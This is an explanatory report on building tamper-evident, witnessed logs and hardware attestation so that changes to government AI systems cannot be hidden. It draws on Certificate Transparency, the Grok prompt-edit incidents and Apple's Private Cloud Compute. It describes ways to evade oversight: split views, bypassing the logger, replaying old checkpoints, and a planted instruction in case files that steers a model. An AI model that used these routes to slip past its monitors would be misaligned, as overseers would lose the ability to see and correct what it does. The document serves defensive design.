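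Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published the first version of the specification in 2013 as RFC 6962, one of a numbered series in which internet engineers set out how systems should work together. The 2021 version, RFC 9162, formally replaces it but is classed as experimental, and software for the older version remained in use. A thread on the project's mailing list, *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), pointed to two programs with proof-checking code, one for RFC 6962 logs and one for a newer "static" kind.

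A static log cuts the tree into small fixed files called tiles, each with up to 256 hashes. A reader's software downloads the few tiles it needs and computes the proofs itself, so an ordinary web server can serve the log. Outsiders, such as a university or a newspaper, could also copy a government's log cheaply.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft with contributors from Google, Apple and Cloudflare, proposes a certificate that carries proof that its issuer has logged it. One purpose is to save space, since certificates are becoming shorter-lived and quantum-resistant signatures are large.

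Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could log any kind of data, given a rule for what may be added. For certificates the rule is simple, because software can check whether a recognised authority signed them. A government log would need its own rule, and a restrictive one would let the operator reject an embarrassing entry on a technicality.

### Logs built for AI records

Several recent designs apply these methods to AI. Most log how AI systems are used, but hashes and trees work equally well on a log of changes.

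| Design | How it protects the record | What a check can establish | What its designers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | Hash chain | Nobody altered the stored file and left the links as they were | Caught 2,000 of 2,000 alterations; 22 microseconds per event |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Chain, a tree for every 100 events, roots on a public blockchain | The record matches the root that the operator published | Caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork tested; 48 microseconds per event |
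| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*) | Signature, outside time-stamp, Merkle log | Nobody without the signing key altered the record afterwards | Rejected all three kinds of tampering tested; records 65 per cent complete |
| Constant-size evidence (Kao) | Signed records of fixed size, linked in a chain | A record matches one event only, and a key holder signed it | 28 microseconds per event; proofs instead of tampering trials |

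Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their protections by adding them one at a time. A plain log revealed no tampering. The chain revealed everything except changes to the last event and forks, in which a recorder keeps two histories with the same beginning. Grouping events into trees also revealed changes to the last event. Forks remained undetected because each history was internally consistent. The system then wrote its tree roots to a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, and every forked history failed to match a published root.

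Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain, or about a quarter of a cent per root. An agency that published one root a day would pay less than a dollar a year, so cost would not be a serious objection. However, the fees are projections, and the tampering tests used simulated activity.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili built a more elaborate system, which packages each run of an AI agent into a signed file. It did well in tampering tests, but these covered only three kinds of attack. The results on missing evidence are more useful. Across ten scenarios, the files contained every expected model call but on average only about 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, partly because the system did not yet capture certain kinds of event. The evaluation also uncovered a bug, since fixed, that had left three streams of evidence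 unrecorded without any warning.

Hashes could not have revealed those gaps, because the records that existed were intact. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found them by listing in advance the records each run should produce. An agency could test its own log similarly by having someone outside the administrators' team make harmless changes of every kind and then look for the entries. NovaFabric also drops records when its storage is full so that the agent never has to wait. Administrative changes should instead wait until the log can accept them.

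In Kao's design, every record is the same size, typically eight to twelve hashes and a signature, whatever it describes. If sizes varied, an unusually long hospital record might reveal that a patient had a scan. A government might want the same property so that nobody could tell a new model from a minor edit by an entry's length. Kao's analysis does not cover an attacker who steals the signing key while the system is running, which is one of the likelier attacks on a government log.

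### What no such log proves

An append-only log cannot prove that its entries are true, that the agency recorded every change, or that everyone sees the same log.

A hash cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Nakrani assumes that the software records events accurately, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that someone holding the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In the benefits agency's entry, for instance, J. Marsh could have reported 125 referrals after the change when the tests had found 189. The log would at least prevent Marsh from quietly correcting the figure once somebody became suspicious. An auditor could also check parts of the entry by hashing the prompt in the live system or running the 2,000 applications again.

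An administrator who bypasses the logging software leaves no entry to delete, so every proof still succeeds. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot ensure that all events do. Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to refuse unlogged certificates. A government would similarly need its AI systems to refuse unlogged changes.

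The proofs also compare a log only with the checkpoints a particular person holds. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator could show different versions to different readers, and conclude that readers have to trust the operator on this point. Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", but it means only that two different logs cannot end in the same link. An operator can still give different links to different people. The tax agency could show its own staff a log that includes entry 6 and show the parliamentary auditor one without it. If she had only ever received checkpoints from the second log, all her checks would succeed.

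## External witnesses and the danger of two versions of the log

An operator creates a split view by showing different versions of a log to different people. The tax agency would have a practical reason to do this, because its technicians need to see entry 6 when they consult the log to check what the live prompt should say. The agency would sign checkpoints for two logs with the same first five entries. The technicians would see a log with all eight entries, and the parliamentary auditor would see one with seven, leaving out entry 6.

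If an agency keeps two versions of its log and adds to each correctly, every proof within each version succeeds. Anyone who holds a checkpoint from both can detect the fraud. If the checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the agency's own signatures prove that it kept two logs. If the numbers differ, the holder can ask for a consistency proof, which the agency cannot produce.

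### Gossip among readers

In a gossip scheme, readers pass on the checkpoints they receive until someone holds two that conflict. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) designed one for web browsers in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*. They assumed an attacker who controls a log and shows a false certificate only to chosen victims, as a government might do to spy on its citizens. The attacker can also plant dishonest browsers and websites among the participants.

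Each browser sends its latest checkpoint with its ordinary requests to websites, and each website replies with a checkpoint it received from an earlier visitor. If the two checkpoints record different log sizes, both sides request a consistency proof from the log. A dishonest operator can ignore these requests, but a missing reply is weaker evidence than two conflicting signatures because a broken server also fails to reply. Participants who hear of such a failure therefore have to query the log themselves.

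Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic from 112 countries, with one user in a thousand taking part (about 2.5 million people). The simplest version added 8.6 connections to the log for every 100 secure web connections. When participants also passed on the consistency proofs, the extra load fell to about 6 connections per 100,000. Around 70 per cent of participants held a checkpoint from the past 24 hours. The simulation measured how well checkpoints spread, but it did not measure how quickly the scheme would catch a real attack. The researchers argue that an attack using a country-wide firewall would probably fail, because one participant who travelled abroad and visited a participating website would expose the two versions of the log.

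A government log might be read only by an auditor, a few journalists and the agency's technicians, and the agency can forbid the technicians to talk to the others. It would not have millions of readers who exchange checkpoints as a side effect of normal use. Gossip would still make a leak easier, because a technician could expose the second log by reading out a number, a 64-character root and a signature, without revealing any entry. But the scheme would then depend on one official's courage, and a usurper uses AI in the hope of not needing officials who might resist.

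### Checks by the network

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) describes a design meant to protect readers who take no action themselves. Routers and switches copy any checkpoint that passes through them unencrypted. A separate computer later asks the log to prove that these checkpoints agree with the version it gives to strangers. It sends the request through a route that hides its connection to the router, such as the Tor anonymity network. The log's operator cannot tell which routers are copying checkpoints or who is asking, so any false version might pass through one of those routers.

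This works against an attacker some distance from the victim, but not against one who controls the victim's whole connection. Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes from about 3,500 networks for 20 days. If the 32 largest networks took part, they would cover 58.1 per cent of the addresses measured on the way to a log at NORDUnet, which serves Nordic universities, but only 31.6 per cent on the way to Google, whose servers are closer to most users. The copying takes little computing power. A programmable network card did it at 10 gigabits a second without slowing down as the share of checkpoints in the traffic rose, while an ordinary Linux machine needed five processor cores to keep up.

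The tax agency's technicians, however, may read their log without leaving the agency's network. Their checkpoints would then never pass through an outside router, so this defence suits a public log with readers across the internet much better than a log inside a ministry.

### Countersigning by witnesses

Witnesses can prevent a split view, whereas gossip and network checks find one after somebody has relied on a false checkpoint. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that witness saw, and readers reject any checkpoint with too few countersignatures. Suppose a university has countersigned the technicians' eight-entry log. It will refuse the auditor's seven-entry log, because an append-only log cannot shrink. If the agency waits until the auditor's log has nine entries, it must prove that the first eight are the ones the university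 accepted, and no such proof exists.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea for bodies that many computers trust, such as certificate authorities and software update services. It assumes that the authority and some of its witnesses are colluding, and that the victim may be unable to reach anyone outside the attacker's control. Gossip fails under that last condition, but witnessing still works because the countersignatures arrive with the checkpoint and the reader can check them offline.

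The CoSi system collects thousands of countersignatures and combines them into one. Each witness *i* has a secret key *xᵢ* and picks a fresh random number *vᵢ*. All witnesses receive the same challenge *c*, a hash of the statement and of values derived from the random numbers. Each replies with *rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ*. The replies add up to (sum of *v*) − *c* × (sum of *x*), which has the same form as a single reply, so a reader can check the total against one combined public key. Witnesses pass partial sums up a tree, so the authority doesn't have to contact each one separately. The combined signature usually takes less than 100 bytes and identifies any witnesses who were absent.

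In tests with network delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. Syta and colleagues added CoSi to Google's certificate log server by changing 315 lines of code. The main drawback is that the authority has to contact its witnesses before it publishes anything, so CoSi does not suit services that sign constantly. The wait would matter little for a log with five changes a week. Such a log would not need CoSi's arithmetic either, since Syta and colleagues consider separate signatures practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses.

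*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for witnesses to cooperate with one another. The log sends each witness its new checkpoint, and the witness replies with the latest one it holds. The log then sends a consistency proof between the two, and the witness stores the new checkpoint if the proof is valid. Readers collect signed checkpoints from the witnesses and accept the newest one that enough witnesses support. The paper assumes that a fixed number of witnesses are dishonest and that honest ones are sometimes offline.

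A simulation on one workstation delayed every message by a tenth of a second. When an eighth of the witnesses were dishonest and the rest were online 99 per cent of the time, a checkpoint reached enough witnesses in about half a second. With a quarter dishonest and the rest online 90 per cent of the time, it took three seconds because the log sometimes had to try again. Readers needed about a fifth of a second to collect the signatures.

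### How many signatures to require

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures. Two conflicting logs need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never does that, so at least that many witnesses have to cheat.

If a log needs signatures from seven of its nine witnesses, two conflicting versions can both be accepted only if at least five witnesses sign both. If only four did, each version would need three more signatures from honest witnesses, who sign only one version. That would take six honest witnesses, and only five are left.

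Requiring signatures from most witnesses lets a few of them stop the log. If a checkpoint needs signatures from seven of nine witnesses, three refusals leave only six, and no new checkpoint is valid. In general, if *k* of *n* witnesses must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough.

| Signatures required from nine witnesses | Witnesses who must cheat to split the log | Refusals that stop every new checkpoint |
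|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

If readers required only four signatures, the operator could show one log to four witnesses and a different log to four others, and no witness would have to cheat. Requiring a bare majority is only slightly safer. According to Syta and colleagues, users of Tor accepted its directory of relays if a majority of nine servers had signed it. Judging by signatures alone, one dishonest server could have been enough to support two conflicting directories by signing both. Syta and colleagues also doubted that nine servers were enough to withstand powerful states.

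A standard rule from distributed systems research requires signatures from 2*f* + 1 of 3*f* + 1 witnesses, so that *f* dishonest witnesses can neither split the log nor stop it. With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, for example, the log can withstand three dishonest witnesses. Syta and colleagues cite this rule as a safeguard against split views, though CoSi lets each reader choose the threshold. A reader who requires only *f* + 1 signatures learns that at least one honest witness saw the checkpoint, but another honest witness may have seen a different log.

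A witness that is offline because of an ordinary breakdown affects the log in the same way as one that refuses to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues show that if *f* of 3*f* + 1 witnesses are dishonest and stay silent, all the honest ones must be online for the log to progress. If nine honest witnesses were each online 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a request for seven signatures would fail about once in twenty attempts. At 99 per cent, it would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. An agency could usually ask again an hour later.

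The arithmetic holds only if everyone relies on the same panel of witnesses. As a contributor to the Sigsum mailing list pointed out, if two readers trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log's operator can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice. For example, if the tax agency's technicians accepted signatures from government departments and the auditor accepted them from universities, the agency could keep two versions of the log without corrupting any witness.

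### Witnesses in operation

Engineers have agreed on a common procedure for witnesses through C2SP, a forum for shared cryptographic specifications. Under its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a log sends a witness the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, a consistency proof and the new checkpoint. The witness must check the log's signature, compare the old size with its own records and verify the proof. If the log has not grown, the root must be unchanged. The witness may keep a request that fails these checks, since it could be evidence against the log.

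The witness must also save the new checkpoint before returning its signature, and it must check and save the checkpoint in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could leave the older checkpoint in its records. The operator could then replace the newest entries, and the witness would have no record of the originals.

Each signature includes a time. According to another C2SP document, *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen by then. The time matters because one attack works even if every witness is honest. Sigsum (2021), a project that logs signatures on software, described an attacker who controls the servers that supply a monitor's data and keeps sending it an old checkpoint with genuine countersignatures. The tax agency could send its auditor the five-entry checkpoint for months in this way.

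She can defend herself by rejecting checkpoints with countersignatures more than a day old. The agency would then have to ask its witnesses to sign again every day, which the C2SP protocol allows even if the log has not changed. Honest witnesses who had seen eight entries would refuse to sign the five-entry version again, so the agency would need at least five dishonest witnesses to keep her accepting it. The protocol's designers have not yet settled how monitors should get enough fresh signatures when a log does not supply them.

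Most witnesses that follow this procedure are still experimental. The most ambitious network began with TrustFabric, a team at Google. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the team's OmniWitness software covered several working logs, including those for Go programming language packages and Android system software. TrustFabric then built ArmoredWitness, a small device with open hardware and software, and placed 15 of them with trusted custodians around the world.

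The team's more recent witnesses run on Google's cloud service. Transparency.dev warns users not to rely on the development witness for any reason and describes the production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, the second for trials close to real use. Geomys, a group of professional open-source maintainers, runs a staging witness on the same machine as its production certificate logs, and its *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs." Sigsum had two test witnesses in 2024 and planned a production one.

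These projects have at least found the delays manageable. Sigsum planned to accept a delay of five to ten seconds while it gathered signatures. Sigstore, a busy log for open-source software, changes so often that two witnesses would rarely see the same checkpoint. So its developers added a "stable" checkpoint every five minutes for witnesses to sign, according to the Sigsum mailing list's *Witnessing for high-traffic log*.

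One operator told the Sigsum mailing list that he planned to ask all witnesses at once, publish as soon as enough had signed, and skip slow ones in the next round. This is sensible for a public log, but in a government log it could hide that the opposition's witness had stopped signing. Readers should therefore be able to see which witnesses are absent as well as how many have signed.

Certificate Transparency never required witnesses. If it had, it might have shown how they work on a large scale. *Collectively Witnessing Log Servers in CT* (2015), a proposal to add them, was submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, and expired in 2016. A newer draft submitted to the IETF (2026) is closer to a government agency's situation. In it, an organisation logs hashes of its own signed records, and the witness must be somebody other than the log's operator.

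### Newspapers and Estonia's registries

Before anyone built witness software, Surety guarded against split views of its log by printing hashes in the New York Times. A forger would have had to print two editions of the paper to show readers different hashes, and readers could keep a copy without any software. However, an agency that printed its root hash every Sunday could still alter Tuesday's entry until that Sunday.

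Estonia has protected state records this way since 2012, when its Ministry of Justice introduced a system from the company Guardtime for the register of wills and inheritances. Other registries, including health records, followed. The registry keeps its data and sends out only hashes. Every second, Guardtime's service combines these with its other customers' hashes in a tree and links the tree's root to the previous ones. It periodically prints a summary value in newspapers such as the Financial Times. Because all customers share the tree, nobody can secretly rewrite one registry's history without disrupting everyone else's.

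A time-stamp shows that a record has not changed since a certain moment. If an official deletes the record along with its time-stamp, nothing is left to check, unless the registry has also time-stamped a log listing all its records. A hash printed in a newspaper gives no protection until the newspaper is published. Estonia's experience shows that a state can anchor its records outside its own control for years without publishing them, but no government there has turned against the arrangement, so it is not evidence of what would happen if one did.

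### Who could witness for a state

A witness needs a small server and a signing key, and it must be willing to refuse to sign. It never has to read an entry, so it needs no security clearance and learns only how many entries there are and when they arrive. Many institutions could therefore serve as witnesses, and they differ mainly in what a government could do to them.

Courts have the authority to refuse a minister and are used to guarding records. But a leader who fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as in an executive coup, would also gain control of their signing keys. The legislature's seat among the witnesses should therefore go to its opposition or its audit office, not to the speaker, who usually belongs to the majority. Opposition parties have the strongest motive to expose a second log. They might also be tempted to withhold signatures to embarrass the government,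 but anyone with the checkpoints and the proof can repeat the witness's test and see that the refusal had no basis.

Universities have the technical skill to act as witnesses and little stake in any particular entry, but many depend on public money. Companies can keep a server running at all hours, but many want government contracts. The vendor of the AI system is a poor choice because some entries may incriminate it. Foreign governments are hardest for a usurper to coerce, but a hostile one could stop the log at a bad moment, and a friendly one might help the usurper. Many voters would also resent giving another country any say over their government's systems, even if it saw only hashes.

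Suppose a state appoints four domestic witnesses (its supreme court, the parliamentary audit office, the largest opposition party and a university) and five foreign ones (two universities, a newspaper, a software company and an allied state's cybersecurity agency). If each version of the log requires seven signatures, a government needs at least five witnesses to sign both versions in order to split the log. Capturing all four domestic witnesses would leave it one short, so it would also have to bribe a foreign witness.

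Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into geopolitical regions with a separate threshold for each. The state could require three of the four domestic signatures and four of the five foreign ones. The total is still seven, but for two conflicting logs to be accepted, at least two domestic and three foreign witnesses would have to sign both. The captured domestic witnesses and one bribed foreigner would no longer be enough. But any two witnesses in the same group could stop new checkpoints by refusing to sign.

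Forcing a witness to cheat is riskier for a government than forcing it to stop signing. A cheating witness signs two conflicting checkpoints, and anyone who later obtains both can prove what it did. A court order, a police raid or a cut cable can silence a witness without creating such proof. Silencing three witnesses would not hide an entry, but it would freeze the log, and the government could then blame the witnesses for blocking urgent repairs and demand an emergency exemption. Syta and colleagues consider a similar problem for a device maker whose witnesses might collude or try extortion. They propose that the device accept an update with few or no countersignatures if its owner installs it by hand. A government has no equivalent of the owner, because the official who would approve the exception may be the one the log is meant to restrain.

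The easiest attack may be to change the list of witnesses. In CoSi the authority chooses the witnesses and publishes their keys, which would let an agency appoint its own. Opening membership to anyone would let an attacker enrol hundreds of fake witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues left changes to the panel for future research. Suppose a government replaces five of the nine witnesses and some readers still use the old list. The two lists name 14 witnesses between them, so two versions of the log could each collect seven signatures without anyone signing both. If the government replaced only one witness, the lists would name ten, and at least four would have to sign both versions. A law could therefore allow only one replacement at a time, require the signatures of seven witnesses on the old list, and delay the change until every reader has the new list.

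Witnesses in different countries can still share an operator or a software supplier. Transparency.dev says that all 15 ArmoredWitness devices count as one "reputational unit", because TrustFabric operates them, and it wants more independent operators. On a panel of nine, those devices should have one vote between them. If five witnesses install updates automatically from the same supplier, whoever controls that supplier can make all five cheat at once, and a faulty update to three could stop the log. To avoid both dangers, no program should run on more than two of the nine witnesses, so the panel needs at least five different programs. The witnesses described above mostly run on two families of software, OmniWitness and Geomys's Sunlight.

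## Making the system refuse changes that were never logged

A witness can vouch only for the log an operator sends it, so the simplest thing a usurper can do is change the system and log nothing. Something similar happened at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. For several hours, the bot brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said the person who made it had bypassed the company's review process. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how this person had such access or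 why nobody noticed at first.

Users caught the change quickly because the answers were absurd. They would have had no such clue if the tax agency's model had given one party's donors higher risk scores.

A change in February 2025 had made Grok ignore sources that accused Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, of spreading misinformation. A co-founder attributed the change to an employee acting without approval. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes the scepticism after the second case, when people wondered why one company had so many rogue employees. A log with signed approvals would at least have shown whose accounts were behind each edit.

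After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish the prompts on GitHub, a site that hosts code along with its history. Two months later Grok began posting antisemitic replies, and xAI's explanation quoted an instruction telling the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that he could not find that sentence in the published history. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and that this was not good enough. He did find a correction from that month in the history, a new line meant to stop Grok from searching the web for Musk's opinions before giving its own (Willison, 2025).

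It is hard to say how complete the repository is now. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page dated the last update to 2 September. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regular releases and listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and two other uses. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, dated the last change to about six months earlier. The repository doesn't show whether xAI left its prompts unchanged in that time or stopped publishing its edits. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's archive leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools and does not apply to customers who reach the model through their own software.

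Asking the model for its prompt is an unreliable check. In July 2025, one user reported that the most expensive version of Grok refused to reveal its prompt, while another user got it to print one. Willison could not tell whether this was the live prompt or something the model had found by searching.

Willison suggested that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would keep staff from forgetting to publish a change, but an administrator who wanted to hide an edit could switch off the script that copies the prompts. Grok worked just as well when the repository was out of date. To prevent this, a government would have to build its AI system so that a new prompt takes effect only after it has been logged.

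### Log first, then load

Suppose the tax agency wants to change its prompt again, and requires signatures from seven of nine witnesses. The change would go through these steps:

1. The deployment software lists everything that determines how the system behaves, including the weights, the prompt, the tools, the filters, the routing rule and the administrators. It hashes each item and then hashes the whole list, which gives a single fingerprint of the configuration.
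2. The proposer and the approver sign the entry, and the software adds it to the log with this fingerprint.
3. The log sends its new checkpoint to the witnesses and waits for seven countersignatures.
4. The software packs the inclusion proof and the countersigned checkpoint together with the configuration.
5. The machine loads the configuration. As it does so, a chip hashes what is being loaded and signs the result. This signed report is the attestation.
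6. Every program that wants to use the system first asks for the attestation and the proof. It checks that a recognised chip signed the report, that the fingerprint matches the log entry, that the proof leads to the root, and that seven witnesses signed recently. If any check fails, the program sends nothing.

The proof is small enough to send with every configuration. Even after ten years of entries, its hashes and the seven signatures would total less than a kilobyte.

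The chip can sign a report that others can verify because its manufacturer gave it a private key, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract, and published a certificate for the matching public key. The program requesting the report also sends a random number, which the chip includes in what it signs, so the machine cannot replay an old report. Researchers have broken the attestation features of widely used chips several times, in some cases by tampering with the machine itself, which a data centre's operator can do without hurry.

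An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one. An administrator could reload a configuration that the agency withdrew two years ago because it was biased, and its old proof would still be valid. Callers therefore need to know which entry is in force. With five changes a week, they could download the new entries and accept only the most recent one for that system.

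The machine could also check the proof and refuse to load anything without one. This is worth doing because it stops mistakes and casual tampering. But the administrator may be able to replace the software that does the checking, and then only someone outside who examines the attestation would detect the replacement.

If Grok had worked this way, the person who edited it on 14 May could still have made the change, but only after recording it. The gate does not test whether a change is lawful, so a biased instruction with a valid entry still passes. Somebody has to read the entry to object to it.

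### A receipt that survives a crash

The software should save the log entry to permanent storage before it activates the change, because an entry held only in memory disappears if the power fails. Otherwise, an administrator could cut the power between the two steps and leave a live change with no record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype designed to address this gap. Beshane's earlier system recorded evidence in the background while requests went ahead, and the published software did not reproduce the performance claimed in its paper, so he rebuilt it on a smaller scale.

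When a request arrives, the new version decides whether a written policy allows it, gives the decision the next number in sequence, and appends a record to a file. In its strict modes, it tells the operating system to push the record to permanent storage before it signs a receipt and returns the decision. If the write fails, the system stops rather than skipping the number, because a later check would have to either excuse or reject the gap. A faster mode doesn't wait for the record to reach permanent storage, and notes on the receipt that the record might not survive a crash.

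Beshane measured the price on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four parallel workers and requests of about 2,000 characters.

| Mode | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, no wait for storage | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, after storage confirms | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Administrative changes are one of the few kinds of event rare enough for an operator to use the strictest setting every time. A tax agency that changes its system five times a week would not notice a 16-millisecond delay, though a company that logs every question to a popular chatbot would notice a hundredfold slowdown.

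The holder of a receipt can also use it later to demand that the operator produce the matching record. A website owner can do the same with a signed timestamp from a certificate log, although the log may sign that timestamp before it adds the record. Here the operator signs the receipt only after the record exists.

Beshane notes that the design assumes requests pass through the guarded part of the program, so it offers no protection against someone who bypasses it. Someone with full control of the machine could replace the code, keys, log and verifier settings together. An operator could also restore the whole folder to an earlier state, which would look valid. A government system should therefore hold each change until the record is saved to the agency's own disk, which protects against accidents, and the witnesses have copies of the checkpoint, which protects against tampering by the agency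 itself.

A crash can also leave an entry for a change that never took effect. This is much less dangerous than an unlogged change, but it would confuse a reader. The software should add a second entry when the configuration goes live, or one that marks the change as abandoned.

### How browsers force certificates into the open

Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers enforce it. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have refused new public certificates unless they come with signed timestamps, typically at least two, from logs that the browser maker recognises. The browser has a built-in list of these logs and their public keys. If the timestamps are missing or do not match, the visitor sees a warning page instead of the website.

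Certificate authorities complied without anyone having to inspect them. An authority that skips the log can still issue a certificate, but its customers cannot use it because their visitors' browsers reject it. The authority does not control those browsers, which run on other people's computers. An attacker with a false certificate must either expose it in a log or have most browsers reject it.

A government that copied this arrangement might have no outside party to enforce it. A website's certificate has to work in the browsers of millions of strangers, but the only program that ever connects to a ministry's AI system may be one the ministry wrote itself.

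### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The fullest example of this arrangement for an AI system comes from Apple. When a task is too demanding for the model on an iPhone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, where a model must process the user's text or emails unencrypted. Ordinary cloud companies can promise not to keep such data, but outsiders cannot verify the promise. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes a design meant to let outsiders verify it.

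The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system. A protected part of the chip loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add code while the server is running. The model files have the same integrity protection. At the factory, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution and seals the server with a tamper switch. Apple checks the server again on arrival while an outside observer watches. Each server then receives a certificate for the keys in its chip.

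Apple also promised to publish a fingerprint of all the code that runs on these servers in an append-only log. Apple calls the log "tamper-proof", but it describes a log from which nobody can remove a release without detection, which fits the weaker term "tamper-evident". The phone encrypts each request only for servers whose attestation matches a release in the public log, so a server running unlogged software cannot read it.

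An attacker who cannot tamper with every server might tamper with one and send a chosen victim's requests there. To prevent this, an outside company relays the requests and hides the sender's internet address, and the credentials that authorise a request do not identify the user. Apple's load balancer therefore cannot pick out one person. This would help a government too, because a usurper might want to tamper with the system for only one district or one list of names, and an attack that has to affect everybody is easier to notice.

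Outsiders can examine the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, announced tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a simulated server. Apple also released some of the source code and offered rewards, including up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on the servers. Before any code was available, the security company Trail of Bits had praised the design in *PCC* (2024) but warned that scrutiny would depend on what Apple chose to release.

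A government should not copy Apple's publication schedule, which allows up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing the software. During that time an outsider can see that something changed but not what, and a seizure of power could be over in far less time. A ministry would need to give at least one outside reader the full contents of each change at the moment it logs the change.

Apple's scheme also protects the information sent to the server, but a government system mostly has to protect the decisions the server sends back. An attested server should therefore sign each answer with a key that its attestation covers. Otherwise an administrator could run the approved system, discard its answers and substitute others.

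### What reverse engineers found in 2026

Two years after the launch, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested how much outsiders can verify. They reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones and confirmed that it uses the protocol Apple describes, and that a program on the device validates each server's attestation. There was also a good deal they could not verify.

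Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the file that the company ships. The log identifies which file is running, but researchers have to work out what it does from machine code. Apple has published only part of the source, and the files lack the labels that would make this easier.

The researchers then tested the tokens that let a device use the service. Each device gets a long-lived token that proves it is eligible, and uses it to obtain further tokens for individual requests. Apple's published code has the server check the signature on the long-lived token, but when Dittmar and colleagues overwrote that signature with zeros, the server still processed the request. They concluded that the check does not seem to be active. Tokens taken from a different Mac also worked, although Apple's documentation described a check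 that the two kinds of token belong together. A supposedly single-use token worked between two and five times.

The immediate harm is small because an attacker still needs a valid token for each request, and Apple had added the long-lived token mainly to handle future abuse of the service. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

Anyone who had read the published code would have been wrong about which security checks were running, even though the service had a public log, attestation and large rewards for finding faults. The study does not establish why the check was inactive. The shipped program may differ from the published source, or a setting may switch the check off. A government could rule out the first possibility by requiring reproducible builds, or by letting an auditor compile the software in its own laboratory and compare the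 hashes. It would also have to log the settings to deal with the second.

Repeated tests can also expose missing entries without any special hardware, and an agency needs them anyway if a vendor runs its model. Dittmar and colleagues put thousands of test questions to Apple's model between December 2025 and early March 2026, and repeated some of them to see whether the model had changed. The answers stayed the same, even though a new model had been announced in January. If the tax agency's auditor repeatedly tested its model on invented tax returns and the scores shifted without a new log entry, she would have grounds to ask why. If the model's answers varied at random, she would have to repeat each test many times.

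### Inputs that the chip does not measure

An attestation describes the software a machine loaded. If that software fetches its prompt from a database each morning, an administrator can rewrite the prompt without changing the attestation. Guidance documents, routing rules and the code behind a tool on another server can also change without affecting it.

Apple's service has some settings that operators can change while the system runs. The table of contents of its security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on the services that read these settings. They may be harmless, but a reader cannot judge that without knowing what they are and when they change.

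The usual solution is to extend the check from one component to the next. The chip measures the loader, and the loader rejects any prompt, document collection or tool definition that arrives without its own proof from the log. Because this rule is part of the loader's code, the loader's fingerprint covers it too. For guidance notes, the loader can rely on the single nightly hash, as long as it rejects any note the hash does not cover.

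Some inputs cannot be logged beforehand because they are the agency's daily work. A tax return or an email to a caseworker might contain the sentence "treat this person as high risk", and the model might follow it. Someone who inserted that sentence into the files of thousands of donors would get much of the effect of changing the prompt without making an administrative change. The gate will not stop this, but the agency can restrict who may write to those files and keep a log of use.

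The software may also record information it has not verified. Beshane's prototype does not check the model identity, user identity or time that a calling program supplies. In a government system, the chip should measure the model directly, so that the entry does not depend on a report from the program that loaded the model.
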